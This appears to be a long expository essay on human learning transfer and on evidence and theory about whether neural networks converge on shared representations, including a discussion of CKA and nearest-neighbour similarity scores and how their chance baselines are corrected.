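Physical space, a concrete domain, seems to help people learn abstract patterns. In online experiments, researchers gave people sequences of four stimuli and asked which of three categories each sequence belonged to. Each category was a pattern of moves on a four-by-four grid, such as up and right, then left, then down and right. For some people the grid consisted of positions on the screen, while for others its two axes were features of a shape, such as colour and spikiness, or of a sound.

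The researchers then rotated the patterns. After excluding people who seemed to be guessing, they found that 35 of 41 recognised rotated patterns of positions, but none of 38 recognised rotated patterns of shapes and none of 26 recognised rotated patterns of sounds. Those who failed had learned the categories by following one feature, such as spikiness, but recognising a rotation requires both features.

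New groups first learned the patterns as positions, and learned which position went with each shape or sound. Afterwards, 36 of 40 recognised rotated patterns of shapes and 29 of 37 recognised rotated patterns of sounds. Unlike the earlier groups, these groups had seen some rotated patterns in training, so they should be compared with a control group that had seen them too. The controls learned to match shapes with sounds instead of positions, which also required attention to both features, but they gained no such benefit. A position on a screen is as concrete as a measuring cup, so concreteness itself can't be what prevents transfer.

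### Near and far transfer

Psychologists call transfer "near" when the new task closely resembles the old one, as when a car driver drives a truck, and "far" when the two tasks have little in common. In 2002 Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed replacing this division with several measures of distance, six of which compare the circumstances of learning with those of use. The table applies these six measures to the market children and to Gick and Holyoak's students. The ratings are a matter of judgement.

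| Dimension | From the stall to a written test | From the fortress story to the tumour problem |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Near: arithmetic in both | Far: war and medicine |
| Place | Fairly near: researchers came to the children | Near: same session |
| Time | Near: days at most | Near: minutes |
| Purpose | Far: earning money, then showing what one knows | Middling: recalling a story, then solving a problem |
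| Company | Middling: a customer, then an examiner | Near: the same researcher |
| Medium | Far: speech and cash, then writing | Near: writing in both |

Children who work in markets often fail to transfer what they know to school problems in the same subject, while students given a hint usually manage to apply what they learned in one subject to a very different one. Difference in subject matter is a poor guide to transfer on its own. But the scheme has no rule for weighing its dimensions against each other, so it can describe the transfer from market to school without predicting how many children will fail.

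Barnett and Ceci also distinguish what people transfer (a fixed procedure or a general principle), how researchers measure it (by speed, accuracy or approach), and whether people have to recall the knowledge themselves or only apply it. A hint removes the need to recall it. The difference between measures explains how Bassok and Holyoak's physics students could show almost no transfer in their approach and still score 94% for accuracy.

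Most of the recent reviews are pessimistic about far transfer. *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement* (Gilbert and Kim, 2026) summarises several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. One, on training in executive functions (such as holding things in mind and resisting distraction), found large gains on similar tasks but no significant gains on distant ones. Two on music lessons found no significant effect on other abilities once they accounted for study quality. Another review calls the failure of trained skills to generalise "an invariant of human cognition". Others are more positive, including some on computer programming and on education in general.

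Most of the negative results come from attempts to strengthen a broad ability by practising something else. They don't contradict the radiation experiments, in which people learned a specific method that solved the new problem.

Gilbert and Kim analyse a rare positive result. In a large American school district, researchers randomly assigned 30 schools to either a reading programme built around science and social studies or ordinary lessons. Because of the pandemic, the comparison schools also received the programme in third grade, so the study compares three years of the programme with one. Fourteen months after the programme ended, children who had received three years of it scored higher in mathematics. Gilbert and Kim estimate that better reading in third grade accounts for about half of this gain.

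The random assignment of schools supports the claim that the programme raised mathematics scores. The estimate of one half is less secure because children were not randomly assigned to read better, although Gilbert and Kim found that it held up even if they assumed that unmeasured factors had a large influence. The published versions of the state mathematics test consist entirely of word problems, so some of the gain may come from children understanding the questions better. In that case, reading is an element that the two subjects share.

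### The dispute over situated cognition

Lave's view that arithmetic is part of the activity it serves belongs to what psychologists call the situated view of knowledge. James Greeno, another leading supporter, described knowing as an ability to take part in particular activities, using what the surroundings offer. In this view, an ability transfers to a new situation if that situation offers the same opportunities and the person has learned to notice them.

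In 1996, John Anderson, Lynne Reder and Herbert Simon disputed four claims they attributed to the situated view: that action depends on the concrete situation, that knowledge doesn't transfer between tasks, that abstract training is of little use, and that teaching must take place in complex social settings. They accepted that some knowledge is tied to its setting, but argued that how closely it is tied depends on the kind of knowledge and on how people learn it. A study that finds no transfer from one task to another shows only that transfer can fail. Greeno replied that the situated view doesn't entail these claims, and that the two sides really disagree about whether to study what is in a person's head or the whole activity.

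The experiments support the claims of Anderson and his co-authors as they state them. Eleven of twelve students applied a war story to a medical problem, and abstract algebra lessons carried over to physics. But half an hour on a different task stopped most students from using a story they still remembered. Lave and Greeno emphasise this kind of dependence on circumstances. Their view is hard to defend as a claim about what people can transfer, but much easier if it is about what people usually transfer.

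John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz objected in 1999 to the way both sides measured transfer. Most experiments give people a new problem and no chance to learn, so they can't show whether earlier learning makes later learning faster. In one of Bransford and Schwartz's examples, college students were no better than fifth-graders at drawing up a plan to save bald eagles, but they asked much better questions about what they would need to find out.

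This objection applies to Bassok and Holyoak's physics students, who might have mastered arithmetic progressions in half the usual time if the experiment had continued. It also applies to market children. A researcher could count the lessons a young seller needs to learn written division and compare that with the number needed by a similar child who has never sold anything.

### Conditions that favour transfer, as predictions about networks

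People transfer more of what they learn to new problems when they get a hint, compare examples, see varied examples, or learn a method abstractly. Researchers could test each of these conditions on neural networks, where random assignment is easy because they can copy a network and teach each copy something different.

Hints help people who have the relevant knowledge but don't think to use it. If a language model fails to use a method in a new setting for the same reason, a sentence pointing it to an earlier problem should raise its score far more than an equally long sentence about something else. A researcher could also test this with activation patching, by copying activity from a run with the hint into a run without it. The two runs should use different numbers so that the copied activity can't contain the answer to the second problem. If the model then solves that problem, it had the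 method but wasn't using it.

Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) consider comparing analogous examples the best-established way to promote transfer. But people need guidance on what to compare. When Catrambone and Holyoak asked students how two stories were alike, the students often mentioned irrelevant similarities, such as a hero who saves the day. In their last experiment, 23 students studied three examples and answered detailed questions about the goals, obstacles and methods. A week later, 74% solved the tumour problem without a hint. The researchers had also reworded the problem to mention rays arriving "all at once", and they tested no group without these aids, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Gray and Holyoak also cite evidence that analogies may harm weaker students.

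The corresponding prediction is that a network will transfer a method better if it learns from passages that present two solved problems together and explain what the solutions share. Copies of the same network should do worse if they learn from the same problems in separate passages, or from passages that point out only that both stories have a hero.

The evidence on varied examples is mixed. In 1983 follow-up experiments, Gick and Holyoak found that two stories helped more than one, and that adding a statement of the principle or a diagram to a single story did little. But Bassok and Holyoak's college students transferred algebra well after studying examples about a single theme. Bassok and Holyoak suggest that years of word problems had already taught these students to ignore the theme. If so, variety should greatly help a small network trained from scratch, and make less difference to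 a language model already trained on many word problems. Every network should get the same number of examples, so that the effect of variety can be separated from the effect of quantity.

To test the effect of abstract teaching, a researcher could train one copy of a network on arithmetic progressions and another on constant acceleration, then test each copy on the other's topic. The algebra copy should transfer more. A linear probe trained to read the constant amount d from that copy's activity on algebra problems should also read the acceleration from its activity on physics problems, and a causal intervention could show whether the network uses that information. The researcher would have to examine the method as well as the answers, since the physics students got the right answers without their formula. The researcher could also count how many further examples each copy needs to master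 the other topic. If the physics copy fails at first but then learns algebra from fewer examples than a copy with no physics training, it has transferred something that the first test did not detect.

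## Theoretical arguments for and against convergence

Huh and colleagues give two reasons why separate learners should end up alike. First, they describe three pressures in training that should push networks towards the same representation. Second, they work out mathematically which representation one kind of learner would reach. Experiments on transfer don't explain why separate learners should converge, because they test how far one learner carries its knowledge from one setting to another.

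### Pressure from more tasks

A network that has to do many tasks has less freedom in how it represents the world, because fewer representations work for all of the tasks than for just one. Huh and colleagues think this applies to language models, because predicting text amounts to doing many tasks at once.

Park (2026) tested the idea in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* by building a small world from 5,075 real cities. Transformers learned to answer geometric questions, such as how far apart two cities are, but saw only a code for each city, not its coordinates. Networks that each learned a different single task arranged the same cities very differently. For example, training on distances produced thread-like shapes, while training on angles produced a sheet.

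Networks that learned two or three tasks were much more alike than networks that learned only one, even when they shared no tasks. Park measured this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two networks' overall geometries from 0 to 1. The average for the multi-task networks reached about 0.85. The single-task networks were about as accurate at their own tasks, so better performance doesn't explain the convergence.

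This is good evidence for the first pressure, but only where every task depends on the same hidden facts, here the cities' coordinates. Park also used a single architecture and calls the evidence partial. A shared geometry did not guarantee transfer, either. Park taught 100 invented cities in the Atlantic to a network already trained on all seven tasks. When the network learned the cities from distance questions, it could not use them in any other task, whereas learning them from angle questions let it use them in all the others to a significant extent.

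### Pressure from size and simplicity

If there is one best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it, so large networks should end up closer together than small ones. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, found that wider networks had more similar representations when trained on artificial data. In *Contextures* (2025), similarity rose with width up to 512 neurons and then fell. The larger networks were trained for the same number of steps and finished farther from the optimum. This fits Huh and colleagues' argument that larger size leads to convergence only when the networks are also optimised well.

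The harder problem is the assumption that there is one best representation. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two linear layers. The first layer turns an input x into a hidden representation W₁x, and the second turns that into the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

so the hidden representation can change while every output stays the same. Take the earlier example of a network that represents 7 as (1, 0) and 8 as (0.8, 0.6). The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.8. Now multiply the second entry by ten and let the next layer divide it by ten again. The vector for 8 becomes (0.8, 6) and the cosine falls to 0.13, but the network gives the same answers as before. Braun and colleagues show that a network can do its task perfectly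 while its hidden representations form the outline of an elephant.

Something else must determine which of these solutions a network learns. Huh and colleagues suggest that training favours simple ones, more strongly in larger networks. Braun and colleagues' results partly support this. The solutions with the smallest hidden activity and output weights all share one geometry, and so do those with the smallest weights throughout the network. But the two geometries usually differ, so networks converge only if training makes them simple in the same sense. A network can be accurate on new examples, or robust to noisy inputs, without belonging to either group. Robustness to noise in the weights does restrict which solutions are possible.

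Huh and colleagues give weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, as one example of a push towards simplicity, but it can also make networks' representations differ. Suppose two linear networks must each output an item's weight in kilograms and its price in rupees. One receives the price in rupees and the other in paise, of which there are 100 to the rupee. The second network has to divide the price by 100 over two layers, and the smallest weights that do this multiply it by 1/10 in each layer. Its hidden layer therefore contains ten times the price in rupees, while the other network's contains the price itself. The networks have the same information and give the same answers, but their hidden layers have different geometries because of the units. According to Braun and colleagues' formula, penalising hidden activity and output weights instead would have given both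 the same geometry. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) proves that weight decay also prevents a universal representation in a more general linear model.

Without weight decay, the same kind of model converges completely. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) consider two linear networks that may differ in depth and width and that receive different invertible transformations of the same data. They prove that every layer of both ends up with the same geometry, apart from scale. The cause is stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. To a first approximation, it minimises not just the average error but

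average error + η × average squared length of the gradient

where η is the size of the steps and the gradient measures how strongly the error on an example depends on the weights. Almost none of the solutions with the lowest error are aligned, but the extra term selects those that are.

Ziyin and Chuang say that none of the previously proposed mechanisms is responsible for the convergence. That seems a little strong, since a broad notion of simplicity could include their extra term, but the effect doesn't require many tasks or a large network. Their proof also assumes that the errors remaining after training are independent of the input, whereas real networks often make larger errors on some kinds of input than on others.

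The most relevant results for language models come from Nielsen and colleagues, who show that if two models give identical probabilities for the next token after every text, and their vectors use every available dimension, then an invertible linear map turns one model's final representations into the other's. Such a map can still stretch the space, as in the example of 7 and 8. If the probabilities are only nearly identical, even this weaker guarantee fails. Nielsen and colleagues construct two models that arrange the tokens differently but both assign almost all the probability to the right one. As the token vectors grow longer, the models' predictions become almost indistinguishable, while their representations of the texts stay as different as before. Some image classifiers they trained also had considerably different representations despite performing about equally well.

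*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesizes that gradient descent tends to split up information that belongs together and tangle the pieces with unrelated information, rather than converge on a simple solution. The resulting network might represent numbers in prices differently from numbers in equations, with nothing to keep the two consistent.

### Where the learners would converge

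Huh and colleagues also derive one possible form for a shared representation. They imagine a world that consists of a series of events. A learner receives pairs of observations, some that occurred close together and others combined at random. It assigns each observation a vector and uses the inner product of two vectors to judge whether the observations occurred close together.

Let P(a) and P(b) be how common two observations are, P(a,b) the probability that a genuine pair consists of them, and p the share of genuine pairs in training. The learner meets a and b as a genuine pair with probability p·P(a,b), and as a random pair with probability (1 − p)·P(a)P(b). The best possible judgement is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

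⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] + log [p / (1 − p)]

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. The second is the same for every pair. Co-occurrence therefore determines every inner product up to the same additive constant.

Suppose a second learner reads captions while the first sees photographs. If each event has exactly one photograph and one caption, and no two events share a photograph or a caption, then two captions occur together just as often as the matching photographs. Both learners therefore get the same PMI for every matching pair, and so the same geometry, although neither has seen the other's data.

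This requires each kind of data to capture the events without loss or noise, which it rarely does. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can fully describe a solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". In a preliminary test, they shortened detailed image descriptions to various lengths and found that language models' representations matched vision models' better when the descriptions were longer.

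The derivation also assumes discrete events, ample data, successful training and a learner whose task is to recognise genuine pairs. The proof therefore doesn't cover language models, which predict tokens, though Huh and colleagues cite evidence that predictive learners also pick up co-occurrence.

A further assumption is that some set of vectors has exactly the required inner products, which isn't true of every table of numbers. Huh and colleagues prove that such vectors exist under a condition they call "somewhat strict", which requires, among other things, that no two different events occur together more often than chance. This would exclude most of the associations we want a network to learn. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and they argue that learners could converge without matching the table exactly.

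*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the PMI table is the same for every kind of data only because the derivation assumes lossless views. This is correct, and Huh and colleagues concede it. The paper also objects that representations can't converge to the table because it is not itself a representation. This seems to be mostly about wording, since two networks can have the same table of inner products whether or not we call the table a representation.

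Real data on colour provide some support. Huh and colleagues counted how often colours occur within four pixels of each other in photographs, and arranged the colours by PMI. They also arranged 20 colours by language models' vectors for their names. Both arrangements roughly matched how similar people perceive the colours to be. But text and photographs plausibly contain similar information about which colours go together, so the derivation ought to work in this case.

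### The same words in a market and a textbook

The derivation also assumes that both learners meet the same events equally often. In an invented example, numerals appear in 10% of sentences and price words such as "rupees" in 20%, both in market talk and in a textbook. By chance, numerals and price words would appear together in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of sentences. They appear together in 8% of market sentences and 2% of textbook sentences. Words such as "sum" appear in 5% of sentences in each setting, and they share a sentence with a numeral in 0.5% of market sentences and 2% of textbook sentences.

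| Pair | PMI in market talk | PMI in the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral and price word | log (0.08 / 0.02) = log 4 ≈ 1.39 | log (0.02 / 0.02) = log 1 = 0 |
| Numeral and "sum" | log (0.005 / 0.005) = log 1 = 0 | log (0.02 / 0.005) = log 4 ≈ 1.39 |

The two learners should have different geometries because one links numerals with prices and the other links them with sums. Adding a constant can't remove the difference, because it would shift both rows equally. Each learner has the right answer for its own setting, and neither lost information or trained badly.

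A learner trained on equal amounts of market talk and textbooks would find numerals and price words together in 5% of sentences, giving log 2.5, or about 0.92. Two learners trained on different mixtures of these sources would therefore be more alike than one trained only on market talk and one trained only on textbooks. Large language models learn from broad, heavily overlapping collections of text, so the theory predicts considerable convergence among them. But it would predict the same convergence if those collections all misrepresented the world in the same way.

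So the theory predicts convergence where settings share statistics and divergence where they don't. Thorndike similarly held that practice carries over as far as two tasks share elements, though he was concerned with a single learner. The theory avoids the vagueness of his view, because a researcher can count co-occurrences before training any network and predict which pairs will differ. For example, numerals might well relate to one another in the same way in market talk and textbooks, and differ only in how they relate to prices.

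Arithmetic requires much more than co-occurrence. The table records how strongly "35" is associated with "rupees", but not how to multiply 35 by 4.

### Do concepts depend on the observer?

Wentworth's hypothesis is about useful concepts in general, so it faces a broader version of the same problem. The best summary depends on the observer's scale. His summary of the box of bouncing balls is enough for a distant observer, but an observer small enough to be hit by a ball would also want to know where the nearest balls are.

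The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* similarly argues that the concepts a system forms depend on its instruments and interests. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, and systems with identical senses may form different concepts if they have different goals. In one example, an agent moves around a six-by-six grid of pixels and can turn each one black or white. If it scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, a short program for playing well will use the concept "top half". If it scores points for a white rim and a black middle, the program will need "rim" and "middle" instead. With unlimited memory, the agent could store an instruction for every pixel and use none of these concepts.

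In a comment replying to the essay, a defender of the hypothesis argues that convergence requires a similar environment and general capabilities, but not similar senses or goals. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. The defender adds that a sufficiently powerful system could do without natural abstractions by simulating everything in detail, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. Reasoning that is both efficient and correct will therefore use them, though less capable systems will use only some of them. Another commenter points out that if both agents played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

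This reply answers most of the essay's examples, since neither a pixel-flipping program nor a black-and-white camera has general capabilities. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test on small networks. But the same defender says the hypothesis would be false if generally capable systems with different goals and constraints failed to converge.

Dependence on the observer probably matters least for numbers, because counting is useful for almost any goal that involves separate objects. A seller and a teacher use 35 for different purposes, but both need it. One commenter gives the counting numbers as an obvious example of a natural abstraction. However, agents who share a concept, such as fairness, may not value it equally.

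### What a shared geometry is about

*The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that even if two networks have the same geometry, this doesn't settle what their representations are about. It draws on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light, we would like to say that the state means "dog" and that the second case is a mistake. But the state correlates just as well with "dog or horse in bad light", so correlation alone can't determine whether it means "dog" or has this broader meaning, under which there was no mistake.

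The same problem arises with numerals. Suppose a direction in a network's activity responds to "35" on a price tag and to "35" on the front of a bus. It might represent the quantity thirty-five, which would make its response to the bus an error, or the written digits, which would make both responses correct. Both interpretations would also fit a second network with the same geometry. The derivation from co-occurrence makes the ambiguity harder to resolve, because the table records only which observations occur together.

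One family of theories, associated with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, holds that a state represents whatever its function is to indicate. In the classical version, functions come from evolution, so language models would have none. Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning and design as well, and emphasises what other parts of the system do with the state. Applying his account to a network would therefore require looking at how it uses its representations. If a network were calculating the price of four coconuts at 35 each, and replacing its activity for 35 with its activity for 40 changed its answer from 140 to 160, that would be good evidence that the network was using the activity as a quantity, at least in that calculation.

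This objection applies only to the strong reading of the Platonic hypothesis, that networks recover the structure of reality itself. But it also matters in practice, because a researcher who finds matching directions in two models may be tempted to give both the same label.

### Linear structure in the models and the data

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer a more modest explanation of why representations align. They suppose that every object has a short list of attributes, and that a network represents the object by adding up one direction for each:

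f(x) = sum over the attributes of x of (weight × direction) + noise

All networks have the same list of attributes, but their weights, directions and noise can differ. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, two objects with many attributes in common will have a large inner product in every network, so each object will tend to have the same close neighbours across networks. The inner products of pairs with little in common depend mostly on the particular network, so the overall geometry can differ.

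Several of their results fit this account. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into a few active features, and found that the features often matched better between image and text models than the original vectors did. Language models and text-embedding models also matched better on common words than on rare ones. The noise seemed to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half as much. If numerals behave like other words, networks should match better on 10 and 100 than on 743.

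On this account, larger networks look more alike because a space with more dimensions has room for more directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other, so attributes interfere with each other less. This differs from the role Huh and colleagues give size, because the networks needn't have come any closer to a single best representation. But the account assumes that networks share a list of attributes and doesn't explain where the list comes from. It could reflect the structure of the world, or the distinctions people make when they write and take photographs.

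The two theories also differ in what they predict for the market and textbook learners. On Bangachev and colleagues' account, both learners could treat price as an attribute of a numeral but give it different weights, and many close neighbours would then be the same in both settings. If the textbook never connected numerals with prices, the textbook learner's weight on price would be close to zero and the theories would agree. Measurements on trained networks haven't settled how much of the geometry is shared. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds convergence only among close neighbours, while Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the method of correcting the scores may have hidden broader convergence.

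## Measured similarity between trained networks

The choice of similarity score partly determines whether trained networks appear to share their whole geometry or only their close neighbours. Most studies use either centered kernel alignment (CKA) or the mutual nearest-neighbour score. CKA, which Park used to compare networks trained on cities, reflects all the distances and directions in a representation, while the mutual nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items lie closest to each other.

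### How the scores work

To calculate CKA, a researcher gives two networks the same n items and puts each network's vectors into a table with one row per item. The researcher then subtracts each column's average from that column. If X and Y are the resulting tables, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries, then in its usual linear form

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator measures how strongly each dimension of one network varies with each dimension of the other, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. Rotating or uniformly enlarging a network's space doesn't change CKA, but stretching it in one direction does. When each network has only one dimension, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation.

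For the neighbour score, the researcher chooses a number k and lists the k items closest to each item i in each network. If these lists are N_X(i) and N_Y(i), then

score = average over all items i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

In an invented example, two networks place six words along a line:

| | cat | dog | trout | salmon | oak | elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
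| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so with k = 1 the neighbour score is 1. But the fish are in the middle in network A, and the trees are in the middle in network B. The correlation between the two rows is 0.50, so CKA is 0.25. With k = 2 the neighbour score falls to 0.5, because the second-closest word to "cat" is "trout" in one network and "oak" in the other, and every other word has a similar mismatch.

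### The first measurements

Huh and colleagues used the neighbour score for their main measurements. They first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and data. They gave all the models the same photographs of places and sorted them by how well they did on a benchmark of varied visual tasks. The models that solved the most tasks were the most similar to each other. These models may also have resembled one another in size and training data, so the comparison can't show that competence itself made them alike.

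For the second comparison, Huh and colleagues gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. They checked whether two images lay close together in a vision model's representations when their captions lay close together in a language model's. Language models that predicted text better matched the vision models more closely. Those that more closely matched the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Vision models trained on captioned images (the CLIP family) matched the language models best, but the match weakened after further training on image classification alone.

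However, the scores between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1. With k = 10, this means that an image and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap from a perfect score is due to noise or to a real difference between the models. Noise could account for much of it, because in a varied collection of images the tenth and twentieth nearest neighbours may be almost equally close, and a small disturbance would then replace many of the ten.

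### Similarity by chance

To judge whether 0.16 is high or low, we need to know the null baseline, which is the score two unrelated networks would get. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić show that for CKA this baseline can be far above zero and rises with the size of the networks.

One cause is width, the number of dimensions in a layer. Suppose two networks produce nothing but random noise in d dimensions each. On average, a dimension of one network has no relation to a dimension of the other, but in any finite sample there will be small accidental correlations. CKA squares these, so the positive and negative ones can't cancel out, and there are d² of them to add up. When the noise is equally strong in every dimension, the expected score is roughly

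d / (n + d)

With 1,024 items, two noisy networks of 256 dimensions would have a CKA score of about 0.2, and two of 4,096 dimensions about 0.8. This baseline is lower for real networks, which usually vary much more in some directions than in others, but it still grows with width. Gröger and colleagues also prove that width inflates CKA when two networks are somewhat similar. If the number of items stays fixed while the networks get wider, the score approaches 1 however weak the true similarity is.

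Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they commonly compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 give 768 pairs, any of which could score high by chance. In simulations with unrelated networks, the best score was clearly higher for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two.

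More capable networks tend to be wider and deeper, so their CKA scores would be higher even if they weren't converging. This matters less for comparisons like Park's, where all the networks had the same architecture and their scores were therefore inflated by roughly the same amount.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep one network's items in order and randomly reorder the other's, so that a photograph of a bridge might be paired with a caption about a beetle. Then they recalculate the score, including the search for the best pair of layers, and repeat this a few hundred times. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. If τ is the score that only 5% of the results exceed, the corrected score is

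(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. An observed score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. It is important to shuffle before looking for the best layers, because correcting each pair of layers separately still leaves an advantage for deep networks.

The neighbour score has a much lower baseline. Each item has n − 1 possible neighbours. If two networks are unrelated, each of the k neighbours on the first network's list has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being on the second's. For k = 10 and n = 1,000, this is 10/999, or about 0.01, regardless of the networks' width. Huh and colleagues' score of 0.16 is therefore about sixteen times the chance level for a single pair of layers, though choosing the best-scoring layers raises the chance level a little.

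### What survives the correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of language and vision models using 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of models. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after the correction. They calculated the Procrustes score for only 48 of the pairs. This score measures how well one network's points fit the other's after the best possible rotation.

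| Score | What it compares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall geometry | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a formula that removes small-sample bias | Overall geometry | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | Overall geometry | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | Near neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | Wider neighbourhood | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappears, but the convergence in near neighbours is almost unaffected. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared language models with models trained on video. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other. It is weaker because networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours, while networks with the same neighbours can differ in overall geometry, as the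 six words show.

The networks do have some overall geometry in common, since all 204 pairs still scored above chance on CKA. The increase in similarity with capability largely disappeared, although a correlation of 0.45 remained for the linear version of CKA. The language models compared (from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families) are far weaker than current ones, so we don't know whether the trend continues.

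*The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests that these findings may be a practical consequence of Fodor's problem, that correlations can't determine what a representation is about. The two problems seem to me to differ in only one respect, though an important one. Researchers can reduce chance similarity by using more items, but no number of items would show whether a direction stands for a quantity or for written digits.

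### Neighbours and distances

Gröger and colleagues also report that the same items are neighbours in different models, but that the distances between them do not match. Their evidence is that most pairs of models scored no better than chance on a version of CKA that gives weight only to items that are extremely close together. But at that scale almost every item is similar only to itself, so there may have been little to compare.

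You, Jang and colleagues (2026) test this more carefully in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. They point out that CKA covers the whole representation and depends on distances, while the neighbour score is local and does not depend on them. The correction might therefore have removed agreement about distances, which would not show whether the agreement is local or global.

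To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global score that ignores distances. They connect all n items with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every item. The tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. Two unrelated models would share about 2/n of them, or 0.002 for 1,024 items. The score was above chance for all of the same 204 pairs after correction, and it generally rose with the models' capability.

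You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends beyond near neighbours to global structure. I think this is only partly right, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of the tree's links. In the example with six words, the two networks share three of their five links (cat–dog, trout–salmon and oak–elm) and disagree on both links between categories. They therefore score 0.6 without agreeing at all about the overall arrangement. Across the 204 pairs, the rank correlation between the tree score and the neighbour score was 0.968, so the two scores may largely measure the same thing.

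Their evidence about distances is more informative. They kept the shared neighbours and links fixed, and gave each one a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

Here D_X and D_Y are the distances in the two models, each scaled to that model's typical large distance. τ now stands for tolerance, and a smaller τ is stricter. If two distances differ by 10%, the link counts for 91% at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01.

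| Tolerance τ | Share of neighbour score left | Share of tree score left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The drop to under 6% means only that the distances rarely match to within a percent or so. If every shared neighbour had the same mismatch, the 85.6% in the first row would correspond to distances that differ by about 17%. Distances may therefore be roughly similar across models, although most distances in spaces with many dimensions are fairly similar anyway.

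You and colleagues also found that stricter matching weakens the link between similarity and capability. For language models, the average rank correlation between size and the neighbour score was 0.91 when distances didn't count, 0.74 at τ = 1 and 0.29 at the strictest tolerance, τ = 0.0001. A uniform drop in the scores couldn't cause this, since rank correlation depends only on their order. But at the strictest tolerance the score depends on a handful of nearly exact matches, so some of the decline in correlation is probably noise.

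### Similarity between language models

Comparisons between language models give much higher scores. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems, 200 each from tests of arithmetic word problems, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and recorded every layer's activity at the last token of each problem. Most of their figures are averages over the 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

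Usama and Chang split each model's layers into two stages. The second stage begins at the first layer where a linear probe can predict better than chance whether the model will get the problem right. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the gap was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. They conclude that models encode a question similarly but produce their answers differently. This fits earlier experiments that joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another. The combined networks worked better when the join came early.

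Their dividing line is questionable, however, because the point where a probe can predict success needn't be where the model's answer is determined. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for the models' deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision stage. Most of the models must write out several steps to solve a word problem, and activity at the last token of the question comes before any of those steps, so a low score there doesn't show whether the models later calculate in the same way.

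### More alike when they fail

Usama and Chang found that models were more alike on problems that few of them solved than on problems that most of them solved. Average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. The gap was about the same when they included two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. If networks converged because they represent the world correctly, they should instead be most alike on the problems they solve. Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over the text on hard problems, which makes their representations less distinctive. Attention was spread more evenly on harder problems in all six models they checked, but this correlation doesn't show that it caused the similarity.

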